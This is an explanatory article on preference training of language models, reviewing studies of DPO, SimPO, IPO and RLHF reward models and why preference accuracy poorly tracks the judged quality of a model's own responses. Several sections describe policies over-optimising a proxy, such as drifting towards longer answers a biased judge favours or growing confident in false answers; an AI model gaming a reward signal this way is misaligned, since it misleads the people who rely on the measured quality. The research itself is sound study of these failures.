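In many runs, both responses in a pair lose probability to outputs that were already likely under the model. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect* and use it to explain why running DPO for too long on off-policy pairs makes even the desired outputs less likely.

The effect comes from the softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one token also raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its own current probability, so tokens that are already likely gain the most. The table shows a step of size 1 on four invented tokens, first when it lowers the unlikely token D and then when it lowers the likely token A.

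| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Lowering the probability of D frees less than one percentage point, yet A gains ten points, mostly from B and C, even though only D was targeted. If the chosen response needs token B at a similar place in the text, that response becomes less likely too. Lowering the probability of A avoids this problem because the freed probability spreads over the alternatives.

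DPO pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. At the token where the two responses diverge, the upward push cancels the gradient terms that are proportional to each token's probability. Later in the rejected response, there is no chosen token in the same context to cancel these terms, so they remain.

So squeezing should be worst when the rejected response was unlikely to begin with. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches this conclusion for models that process both images and text, and calls such responses easy negatives. DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, but in the paper's analysis it often doesn't shrink enough to prevent the squeezing they cause. Off-policy datasets contain many easy negatives, since another model wrote the rejected responses and the policy might never have produced them. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026)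 notes more generally that two policies can improve equally on the same pairs while redistributing probability very differently.

### The ECHO study

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a model breaking down while its ranking figures stay good. Its main experiments use a relative of SimPO that ranks four responses at a time, scores each by its average log-probability per token, and has no reference model. The training data were 5,383 lists of responses to driving situations, each ordered by how severe the physical consequences would be.

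They trained Llama-2-7B on these lists for 504 steps, or three passes through the data. On 600 unseen lists, the model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time and ordered more than 94% of all pairs correctly. But in 96% of samples its text degenerated, usually into endless repetition of "textt", a token that the original model had ranked near the bottom of its vocabulary. This token received 89% of the probability that training took away from other tokens.

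Squeezing can't explain that, because it favours tokens that were already likely, whereas the tokens that took over in these experiments typically started 17 to 39 nats behind the model's favourites. Li and colleagues found the cause by comparing the model's final hidden states before and after training. They split the change at each position $t$ into a part that is the same everywhere and a remainder:

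$$\Delta h_t = \bar b + r_t$$

They call the shared part $\bar b$ the *common-mode offset*. It pointed in almost the same direction for every prompt and for both chosen and rejected responses.

This kind of shift barely affects a ranking loss. If one junk token takes 99% of the probability at every position, every other token becomes 100 times less likely. The average log-probability per token then falls by 4.6 nats in both the chosen and rejected responses, so the difference between them doesn't change. In four collapsed runs, adding only the offset to the original model lowered both averages by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed their difference by just 0.2 to 2.7 nats.

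Four interventions test whether the offset causes the collapse or merely accompanies it.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add only the offset, or only the remainder, to the original hidden states | The offset alone puts the junk token on top at nearly every position of the rejected responses; the remainder rarely does |
| Hide the offset from the loss on the rejected responses during training | No junk token takes over in the main Llama-2 setting |
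| Inject the offset into an untrained copy of the model | The junk token dominates on every held-out prompt; random vectors of the same length have no such effect |
| Subtract half of the offset's effect on the logits of a collapsed model | Degenerate responses fall from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts |

These results are convincing for the runs they cover. Subtracting the offset stopped the repetition but didn't make the model good, because it had never learned the answer format. An offset isn't harmful in itself. Plain supervised training on the chosen responses also produced one, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. An offset does damage only if it lifts one token above the token the model previously ranked highest, and even then it may not.

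Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base-model lineages with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and 14 of them collapsed. Six collapsed within the original three passes, and the other eight only when trained for nine or eighteen, which is far more than most people would run. The paper counts a run as collapsed if one token absorbs most of the displaced probability, which is a broader definition than the word suggests. In three of the 14 (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B), fewer than a quarter of the samples failed the checks for degenerate text, although these can miss nonsense that keeps changing or that starts only after the answer ends.

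Held-out accuracy gave no warning. It levelled off between 0.93 and 0.97 within 300 to 500 steps, both in the runs that collapsed and in those that the researchers had protected, while margins went on to three or four times their value at that point. (These accuracies evidently belong to the driving lists, as no UltraFeedback run scored above 0.79.)

The choice of loss made a large difference in an experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained models on UltraFeedback pairs with several losses. For each of 300 held-out prompts, they then used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to compare one sample from each trained model with one from the starting model.

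| Starting model and loss | Passes | Held-out accuracy | Degenerate samples | Win rate against start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, per-token ranking | 3 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 3 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 99% | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B, SimPO | 3 | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.7% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B, SimPO, all weights trained | 9 | 0.60 → 0.76 | 80% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 3 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 3% | 68% |
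| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 9 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 1% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT, SimPO | 3 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 1.3% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT, SimPO | 9 | 0.62 → 0.75 | 0% | 34% |

DPO did not degrade the model at any point. Li and colleagues point to how far each loss keeps pushing the chosen response ahead of the rejected one. With their settings, the per-token loss pushes until the chosen response leads by about 42 nats per token, SimPO until about 2.4, and DPO, which sums over the whole response, only until about 0.3. The reference model doesn't explain the difference, because adding one to the per-token loss changed nothing. Summing may also help in a way they don't test. If a junk token lowers the log-probability of every token in both responses by 4.6 nats, a chosen response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one loses an extra 230 nats, and DPO's loss would rise sharply.

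A model trained with SimPO can deteriorate without collapsing into repetition. After three passes over the training data, starting from the base model, almost none of its samples were repetitive, yet the judge preferred the original model's text on more than 90% of prompts. The displaced probability was spread thinly over the vocabulary, and the samples were strings of unrelated words.

Across 17 runs that started from Llama-2-7B, held-out accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the win rate, and −0.79 when a second reward model was the judge. Runs that ranked responses more accurately therefore tended to write worse ones. Several features of the comparison make this weaker evidence against preference accuracy than the correlations suggest.

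The 17 runs mix different losses and fall into two clusters. Six of them (three with DPO and three with a supervised term that keeps the chosen response likely) have accuracies of 0.63 to 0.66 and win more than half of their comparisons. The other 11 have accuracies of 0.67 to 0.76 and win 6% to 26%. For those 11 alone, the correlation recalculated from the paper's rounded figures is only about −0.3, which could easily be chance. The −0.78 therefore mostly reflects the difference between gentle and aggressive losses, and is weak evidence of what a rise in accuracy means within a single run.

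The accuracy here must be a form of likelihood-ranking accuracy rather than the implicit-reward accuracy in a DPO log, because the untrained Llama-2 scores 0.60, whereas an untrained policy ties on every pair by implicit reward. SimPO and the per-token loss train likelihood ranking directly and DPO doesn't, so DPO's accuracies are low by design. All 17 runs also started from a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The only judges were two reward models, which sometimes disagreed widely. One run won 24% of its comparisons according to one judge and 45% according to the other.

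The last two rows of the table avoid most of these problems. Both runs use SimPO's published settings, with the same loss, data and starting checkpoint, which SimPO's developers had already fine-tuned on instructions. Going from three passes to nine raised accuracy from 0.67 to 0.75 and lowered the win rate from 63% to 34%. With 300 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the drop is far too large to be sampling noise. Accuracy and judged quality moved in opposite directions without any visible collapse, although this comes from only one training run at each length, with one method and more passes than usual.

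### Longer responses

Preference accuracy uses fixed texts, so it also can't show that the policy's own responses are getting longer. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and others in which models wrote longer and longer responses during DPO training, while their win rate stopped improving at some point. A policy that has learned to favour length will rank the 150-token kettle answer above the 100-token one, and the pair will count as correct whether the policy now writes 150 tokens or 600.

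To test how much of the implicit reward length alone explains, Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratio between policy and reference model on the number of tokens, using each model's own samples. Length explained much more for a model with 1 billion parameters than for models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. It also explained more when a higher beta kept the policy close to the reference model. They interpret this to mean that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, learns the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected responses. If that is right, raising beta can't be relied on to keep responses from getting longer. A variant of DPO that penalises length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but quality still declined with too much training, so length can't be the only problem.

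### Confident errors

A policy can also become more certain of false statements on subjects that the preference pairs don't cover. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 such errors each and the tuned versions 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many depending on the model. When they sampled the tuned models ten more times on these questions, 68% of the errors recurred as the same false answer, so asking repeatedly would not expose those errors.

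The exact multiples are unreliable. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35.4 times in one of the paper's comparisons and 10.0 times in another. Part of the increase comes from the chat format, and with bare prompts it was 4 to 14 times in the three models tested. More importantly, this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because an instruction-tuned model has also been through supervised fine-tuning and often other training.

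A separate experiment does. Huang and colleagues ran DPO on the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B for ten passes through the data.

| Passes of DPO | Confident errors | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,615 | – |
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 46.8% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 45.8% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% |

The first pass made almost no difference, but by the eighth, confident errors had risen by almost half. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise to DPO's unbounded margins and offer a supporting theorem. The theorem doesn't establish the link by itself, because a growing margin between two responses need not make any answer to another question more certain. Better evidence comes from their modified version of DPO, which stops increasing the margin once it reaches a maximum. After ten passes over the same data, the model trained this way made 1,480 confident errors and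 kept its factual accuracy at 47.6%. The effect may not be universal, however, because Qwen3-8B, which started out less certain of its answers, showed no comparable growth in confidence under ordinary DPO.

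## How well accuracy tracks the judged quality of a model's own responses

Preference accuracy takes much less work to measure than win rate, and it would be a good substitute if the two rose and fell together. Several studies that measured both for the same policies found that they often rise together early in a run. Later in the same run, and between runs with different settings, accuracy poorly predicts which policy writes better responses. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old or small. Two studies from 2025 and 2026, which cover newer models and a different kind of task, also found that accuracy and win rate agree in some cases and conflict in others.

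### During training

Zephyr-7B, the open chat model from earlier sections, provided an early reason for caution about training accuracy. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a base model, Mistral 7B, for one pass on about 200,000 dialogues from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with a beta of 0.1. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring of the four responses as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one.

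Training accuracy was perfect after one pass of DPO, which suggested strong overfitting, but the best model was trained for three passes.

| Training | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

GPT-4 judged the responses on both benchmarks. MT-Bench rates answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10, and this version of AlpacaEval compares responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. One pass of DPO added 0.4 points to the AlpacaEval win rate, well within the standard error of about 1.2. Two more passes added another 4.5 points, although training accuracy had already reached 1.00. Stopping when it reached 1.00 would have missed most of the improvement on AlpacaEval and about half of it on MT-Bench.

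Longer DPO training made the model worse when supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one pass. Once training accuracy is stuck at 1.00, it doesn't show whether a run is still improving or getting worse.

Chen and colleagues tracked the likelihood-ranking accuracy of Pythia 2.8B during DPO. At each checkpoint, they also measured a win rate by having GPT-4 judge 500 of the model's responses to training prompts. They compared both measures with how far the model's weights had moved from their starting point. Accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to the reference model. Further away, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

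The loss on test pairs was still decreasing when the win rate began to fall. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training pairs and does worse on new ones, would have raised the test loss. A developer who stopped the run at the lowest validation loss would therefore have stopped too late.

To vary how strongly the reference model influenced training, Chen and colleagues added a factor $\gamma$ to the DPO loss. With $d$ for the chosen response's current lead in log-probability and $c$ for the rejected response's head start under the reference model, the new loss is

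$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(d + \gamma c)\big)$$

Ordinary DPO has a $\gamma$ of 1. At $\gamma = 0$, the reference model drops out of the loss, which then directly rewards ranking the pair correctly by likelihood. The argument behind Theorem 4.1 still applies, so the ranking becomes correct when the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$. For the kettle pair, with a head start of 20 nats and a beta of 0.1, that threshold is 0.693 at $\gamma = 0$, 0.127 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.018 at $\gamma = 2$, so a small $\gamma$ makes high ranking accuracy much easier to reach.

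They trained models at nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. Accuracy and win rate moved together more closely at the higher values, where the reference model had more influence. To explain this, they speculate that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability that the model acquired in pre-training.

These results come from one model and one dataset. They also concern likelihood-ranking accuracy, not the implicit-reward accuracy in a training log. Likelihood-ranking accuracy rose only modestly during the DPO run. The results support a general expectation that accuracy is more informative near the reference model, but they don't establish the distance at which it stops being informative.

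The 2024 over-optimisation study by Rafailov and colleagues found that the decline in win rate can begin early in training. They trained models on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the runs that moved far from the reference model had their best win rate after only a quarter of the first pass, or about 180 steps at their batch size of 128. The first 150 steps were a warm-up with a reduced learning rate. No pair had yet appeared twice, so repeated exposure can't explain the decline. They evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later.

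(One of their captions, for the smaller models, associates the decline with a low KL budget. The main text associates it with a wide one, which fits the rest of their results better.)

Across runs, the rise and fall of win rate with KL divergence closely follows a formula from earlier work on reward models:

$$R(d_{\text{KL}}) = d_{\text{KL}}\,(a - b\log d_{\text{KL}})$$

Here $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. If $R$ is the gain over the reference model, it peaks at $\log d_{\text{KL}} = a/b - 1$ and returns to zero at $\log d_{\text{KL}} = a/b$. A policy therefore has no gain left when $d_{\text{KL}}$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The exact shape is uncertain, because a simple parabola in $d_{\text{KL}}$ fits the win rates about equally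 well.

### Between runs with different settings

Rafailov and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that choosing the most accurate of several models trained with different settings will find the one with the best responses. They trained with three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), seven values of beta and three model sizes, and plotted each policy's implicit-reward accuracy against its win rate. The two measures had little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC, and a weak positive correlation for IPO that came entirely from model size. Larger models ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries, but among models of the same size, accuracy and win rate showed no visible relation.

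The training loss tracked judged quality no better than accuracy did. This surprises anyone used to pre-training, where a lower loss fairly reliably indicates a better model.

Noise may explain part of the missing correlation. Each measurement used 256 held-out prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for both accuracy and win rate. If the true values also had a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, and the errors were independent, even a perfect relation would produce a measured correlation of about 0.5. Using the same prompts for every run makes the errors partly cancel, so noise probably lowers the correlation by less than this. Noise can't explain the whole gap, since the rise and fall of win rate with KL divergence was clearly visible in the same data.

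A rise and fall in win rate can also hide its relation to accuracy. In an invented example, accuracy at five distances from the reference model is 0.60, 0.625, 0.65, 0.675 and 0.70, and the win rate is 50%, 56%, 60%, 56% and 50%. The correlation over all five points is exactly zero, but it is almost perfectly positive over the first three and almost perfectly negative over the last three. Rafailov and colleagues' flat scatter plots are therefore compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that the two measures rise together and then diverge. Even so, accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between finished runs, because it doesn't show which side of the peak a run is on.

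More recent evidence comes from an AI agent that handles customer-service requests. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to make better use of tools, such as a function that looks up a reservation. The agent attempted 375 tasks from tau2-bench, a benchmark of airline, retail, telecom and banking requests. The benchmark checks whether the agent left things in the right final state, and no judge reads the responses for style.

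The preference pairs came from the agent's own attempts. When the agent had both succeeded and failed at the same task, a program searched for the point where the two attempts diverged. The action from the successful attempt became the chosen response, and the action from the failed attempt became the rejected one. After pairs whose labels contradicted the benchmark's annotations were removed, 161 remained. Tang then tested 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and training length on the full benchmark and reports the training figures for three of them.

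| Outcome on the benchmark | Accuracy | Average margin | Chosen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result of the 16 | 0.93 | 2.83 | +0.03 |
| Overfitted, banking score fell to 0.01 | 0.91 | 3.93 | −0.28 |
| Catastrophic forgetting in airline and retail | 0.94 | 5.05 | −1.16 |

The three runs had nearly the same accuracy despite very different results on the benchmark. The run that did the most damage had the highest accuracy, but the difference between 0.94 and 0.93 is too small to be meaningful, since it amounts to one or two pairs even if all 161 were used. The margin was misleading, because it was largest in the worst run.

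Among these runs, the sign of the chosen response's implicit reward distinguished the good run from the bad ones, and Tang reports that it was the most useful signal across all 16. The table omits the other 13 runs, so the evidence for this broader claim is thin. A fall in the chosen response's probability also occurs in many successful DPO runs, as the previous section explained.

The best run raised the average score from 0.338 to 0.355, but this benefit is less certain than the failures of the other runs. In the two domains with most of the gain, 40 tasks improved and 25 got worse, a little under two standard errors from an even split. Tang also picked this run as the best of 16 on the same tasks that measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate it.

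### Between training methods

Accuracy and judged quality conflict most sharply in comparisons between policies trained in different ways. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies with the same IPO loss on two sources of pairs. The *offline* policies learned from a fixed dataset, as in ordinary DPO. The *online* policies generated two new responses to each prompt during training, and a preference model (a network that predicts which of two responses is better) labelled them. The preference model had learned from the same fixed dataset, so the online policies had no additional source of human judgement.

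The "true" preferences in this experiment were known because they came from a model with 11 billion parameters, called the golden preference model. It labelled every pair in the fixed dataset and later judged the policies' responses. The policies had 770 million parameters in the main experiments. Each policy's win rate was measured against a strong baseline policy that had trained online with the golden model.

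The offline policies were clearly better classifiers, but the online policies generated better responses. The offline policies' implicit-reward accuracy on the fixed dataset rose from chance to between 60% and 70%, while that of the online policies stayed at about 50% or slightly below. However, the online policies reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), and they generally had a higher win rate at a given KL divergence. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy and win rate showed little correlation.

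A successful policy can have an accuracy of only 50%, which Tang and colleagues explain by the way the training pairs change during online training. As soon as the policy gets slightly better at ranking the current batch, it starts producing different responses, and the next batch contains those. Because it never trains on a fixed set of pairs, the policy learns to write better responses without becoming good at ranking two old ones that it would no longer write.

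That doesn't explain why some accuracies were below 50%. Length may be one reason. If the chosen responses are longer on average, their implicit rewards would tend to fall further than those of the rejected responses as the policy moves away from the reference model.

The gap narrowed with larger policies of up to 11 billion parameters but remained on most tasks. The experiment tested only a type of model that few developers now use for chat, and it measured accuracy on the pairs used to train the offline policies. It shows that a policy can write well with a preference accuracy near chance, but not that raising accuracy makes a policy worse, because the online policies weren't trained to rank those pairs.

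A similar problem affects the rank correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and win rate in the ECHO study, which also mixed different training methods.

A newer study found agreement and conflict in the same experiments. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, changed DPO to take account of how strong each preference is. Their method uses comparisons between two preference pairs, where a label records which pair shows the bigger difference in quality. If $m_s$ is the policy's margin on the pair with the stronger preference and $m_w$ its margin on the other, the loss is

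$$-\log\sigma(m_s - m_w)$$

Training treats $m_w$ as a constant, so it can lower the loss only by raising $m_s$. The full method also keeps $m_w$ between zero and a maximum and computes it from a slowly updated copy of the policy, because the loss was otherwise unstable.

They trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and constructed the strength labels automatically from its scores. They report that the new method improved both test accuracy and the quality of the model's own responses compared with several versions of DPO, including one that had access to the true score differences. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have favoured the better method in this comparison.

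The conflict appeared between two variants of the method. The first used every preference pair equally often as the stronger one in a comparison. The second drew comparisons at random, so pairs with strong preferences were the stronger one more often and had more influence on training. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the first variant had the highest test accuracy, about 8 points ahead of the nearest baseline, but the paper recommends the second for a model that has to write well.

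This happened because the first variant got more of the pairs with small differences in quality right, but fewer of the pairs with large ones. Accuracy weights all pairs equally, so many correct choices on close pairs can outweigh a few errors on pairs that differ widely. Suppose a test set has 60 pairs whose responses differ by 0.5 points in quality and 40 whose responses differ by 3.

| | Weak preferences correct | Strong preferences correct | Accuracy | Accuracy weighted by quality difference |
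|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 50 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 80% | 77% |
| Policy D | 40 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 78% | 89% |

Policy C has the higher accuracy in this invented example, but it fails on 10 of the 40 pairs where choosing the wrong response does real harm, while Policy D fails on only 2. A model that hasn't learned to avoid clearly bad responses will probably produce more of them.

Accuracy and quality seem to rise together most reliably when they have a common cause, such as a larger model, as in the IPO results, or more informative data. When Qi and colleagues cut responses to a quarter of their length, both the accuracy of a reward model and the win rate of a policy trained with DPO fell. Accuracy can increase without such a common cause when researchers change a setting that mainly controls how strongly the model is trained on the same pairs, such as beta, the learning rate or the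 number of steps.

### Why ranking and writing come apart

A model can rank the pairs correctly and still write poorly, because most of the bad responses it might write appear in none of the pairs. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which training could produce a model that classifies preference pairs well but writes poor text.

The implicit reward of DPO's optimal policy equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, so that policy would rank every pair of responses correctly, including pairs of its own. Tang and colleagues found that their trained policies, including the online ones, ranked their own samples no better than chance, to within the precision of the measurement. Two samples from one policy are often similar in quality, which makes them harder to rank than the pairs in a typical dataset. Even so, the offline policies' accuracy of 60% to 70% on the dataset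 didn't carry over to the text they wrote.

In the same study, Tang and colleagues tested whether online policies do better simply because they train on a wider range of responses than the fixed pairs contain. They saved every pair that an online run had generated and trained a new policy on them offline. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the online advantage disappeared, except on the general chat task. The pairs were the same, but the policy no longer trained on each one when it was likely to generate such responses itself. Mild shuffling did little harm, so the pairs don't have to match the policy's current responses exactly.

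The quality of the responses in the fixed dataset was not the main problem either. They built a new dataset in which both responses to each prompt came from a fully trained online policy with a high win rate. Offline training on these much better responses improved the starting model only slightly. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the model before preference training. A pair seems most useful when it helps the policy choose between responses it might actually write. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that accuracy tracks win rate when the policy is close to the reference model, since such a policy still writes responses much like the reference model's.

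The tool-calling study shows how fixed pairs can miss failures that occur in use. In the telecom domain, about half of the agent's attempts ended because it used all 50 of its allowed steps looking up information and never took an action. When it did act and finished the conversation, its actions were correct about 95% of the time. The pairs taught it which of two actions to take at a point where a successful and a failed attempt diverged. They gave no direct signal for attempts that never reached an action, so an agent could rank every pair correctly and still run out of steps. The telecom score stayed between 0.465 and 0.480 with and without DPO.

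Pairs can also differ from real use in the prompt. In an earlier version of the same system, Tang trained the agent on pairs that lacked the planning instructions it received in deployment, and its average score fell from 0.349 to 0.296. The later version included the instructions in the training pairs, and the score improved. Several other things changed between the versions, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference. But accuracy measured on pairs with the same wrong prompt as the training pairs can't reveal such a mismatch.

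Rafailov and colleagues suggest a further mechanism that involves continuations the model has never seen. A language model writes one token at a time, so each choice depends partly on how well the response can continue from there. They show that a DPO policy can be described as if it estimated this. If $v_i$ is the estimated worth of continuing with token $i$, the value of the current position is

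$$V = \beta \log \sum_i \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\, e^{v_i/\beta}$$

When beta is small, the largest $v_i$ dominates the sum, so a single overestimate can make the position look good. Suppose there are ten possible next tokens, equally likely under the reference model, and all are truly worth 0. The estimate is 1 too high for one of them and 0.11 too low for each of the other nine, so the errors average about zero. $V$ is 0.07 at a beta of 1, close to the correct value of 0, but rises to 0.77 at a beta of 0.1.

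Preference pairs contain few of the possible continuations, so training leaves most errors in the policy's value estimates uncorrected. The policy could rank the pairs in its data well and still drift towards text whose value it overestimates. Rafailov and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the weak relation between accuracy and win rate, but they didn't measure these estimates in their language models.

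### The case for win rate

Win rate avoids the gap between ranking and writing because it starts from what the policy writes. If $\pi_0$ is the model that supplies the comparison responses and $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, the win rate is

$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big], \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \quad y' \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$$

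The win rate is an average over prompts and both models' responses, so each response counts in proportion to how often the policy produces it. A recurring flaw in the policy's responses therefore lowers the win rate even if no preference pair contains an example of it.

Policies A and B from the three-answer kettle example show the difference, since they had the same margin, loss and accuracy. Suppose judges prefer the careful answer to the hasty one 75% of the time and to the bleach answer 99% of the time, and prefer the hasty answer to the bleach answer 97% of the time. The next table gives each answer's chance of beating a response from the reference model, which writes the careful, hasty and bleach answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

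| Answer | Chance of beating the reference model | Share of policy A's responses | Share of policy B's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Hasty | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Bleach | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Win rate | | 52% | 14% |

Policy A's win rate is only slightly above 50% because it also recommends bleach a little more often than the reference model does. Accuracy would not reflect that either.

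Measuring win rate also requires choosing between two responses, the same kind of judgement that produced the training labels. Some researchers instead plot average reward against KL divergence to see how much a policy improves per unit of divergence. This requires a reward function that is reliable on new text, and Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear how well rewards describe successful alignment.

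A win rate is an incomplete measure of quality. It depends on the prompts and on the comparison model. Zephyr won 90.6% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, which leaves little room to show further improvement. The win rate is also an average, so a policy that gives slightly better answers to most questions and dangerous answers to a few can have a high win rate.

### Judges that favour length and style

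The most serious objection to win rate is that the judge may reward the wrong things. Chen and colleagues point out that who the raters are and how many there are can bias even human win rates. Language-model judges have their own biases, and several studies that Chen and colleagues cite found that many such judges fail to detect when a response doesn't follow the instructions. Tunstall and colleagues note that GPT-4, the judge for both of Zephyr's benchmarks, is known to favour models trained on its outputs and to favour long answers even when they may be incorrect.

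Both biases could have helped Zephyr. GPT-4's scores determined the chosen responses, so DPO trained the model towards GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 then judged the result. The improvement from one pass to three may partly reflect a closer match to those preferences. Human ratings of the same models would help show how much of the improvement users would notice.

Correcting win rates for length can change which model looks better. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version of DPO that penalises length had higher length-corrected win rates than ordinary DPO, but lower uncorrected win rates in part of the range of KL divergences. Anyone claiming that one method beats another should therefore state whether the win rate is corrected for length. Bias towards whichever response comes first is easier to handle, and Rafailov and colleagues randomised the order to address it.

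Biased judges may explain some of the disagreement between accuracy and win rate, but not all of it. If careful people labelled the training pairs and the judge was a language model that favoured long answers, a policy could improve by the labels' standard and get worse by the judge's. This may have contributed to results such as Rafailov and colleagues' comparison on Reddit summaries, where GPT-4 Turbo judged models that had learned from other raters' preferences. It can't explain Tang and colleagues' results, because the golden preference model both labelled the pairs and judged the responses. The offline policies were better at predicting that model's preferences between old responses, but it still preferred the responses that the online policies wrote. Biased judging also can't explain the failures in the tool-calling study, because the benchmark checked the outcome of each task.

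Judge bias can also make accuracy and win rate agree when neither reflects real quality. If the chosen responses in a dataset are mostly the longer ones, a policy can raise its accuracy by learning to favour length. It will then probably write longer responses, and a judge that also favours length will prefer them. Both numbers go up, even if users find the answers no more helpful. Agreement is more convincing when the judge and the labels come from different sources, when response length has stayed about the same, or when the task has an outcome that doesn't depend on preference.

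## When a separate reward model is accurate but trains a worse policy

In RLHF, developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy, on the assumption that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. This is true on average in some experiments, but there are enough exceptions that accuracy is a poor way to choose among several good reward models.

A reward model's accuracy tends to predict the results of *best-of-n sampling* better than those of reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest, without any change to the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or a related algorithm.

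### Ten reward models with known errors

Testing the assumption requires knowing which responses are truly better, and human labels are too noisy and expensive for that. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used reward models in place of people. They trained ten from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Then they treated each one in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gives 90 combinations. For each combination they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it was optimised for the proxy:

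$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are optimised for the proxy and for the gold reward. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold reward, and a negative value means optimising for the proxy made the policy worse than the starting policy.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, which seems harsh for correlations of that size. Their other measure is closer to the developer's problem. They took the policy trained with the most accurate proxy, found its rank among the competing policies, and averaged the reciprocal of that rank. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. A policy that always ranked second would score 0.50,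 and picking one of nine proxies at random would give 0.31. Choosing by accuracy is therefore much better than choosing at random, but it often misses the best reward model.

The study's design may make accuracy look more predictive of policy quality than it is. All ten reward models had the same architecture and starting point, and differed mainly in how many bad labels they had learned from, which affects both accuracy and the policy. Public reward models also differ in size, training data and the spread of their scores. The 90 combinations are also far from independent, because they involve only ten reward models.

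How well accuracy predicted results depended more on the quality of the test responses than on which model produced them. Sampling the responses from the model about to be optimised did not consistently help. Accuracy's correlation with PPO results rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, but its correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results best on pairs of a middling response and a poor one, and PPO results best on pairs of a very good response and a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to rank high-quality responses correctly. A benchmark that pairs good answers with obviously bad ones measures a skill that matters little once training has removed the bad answers.

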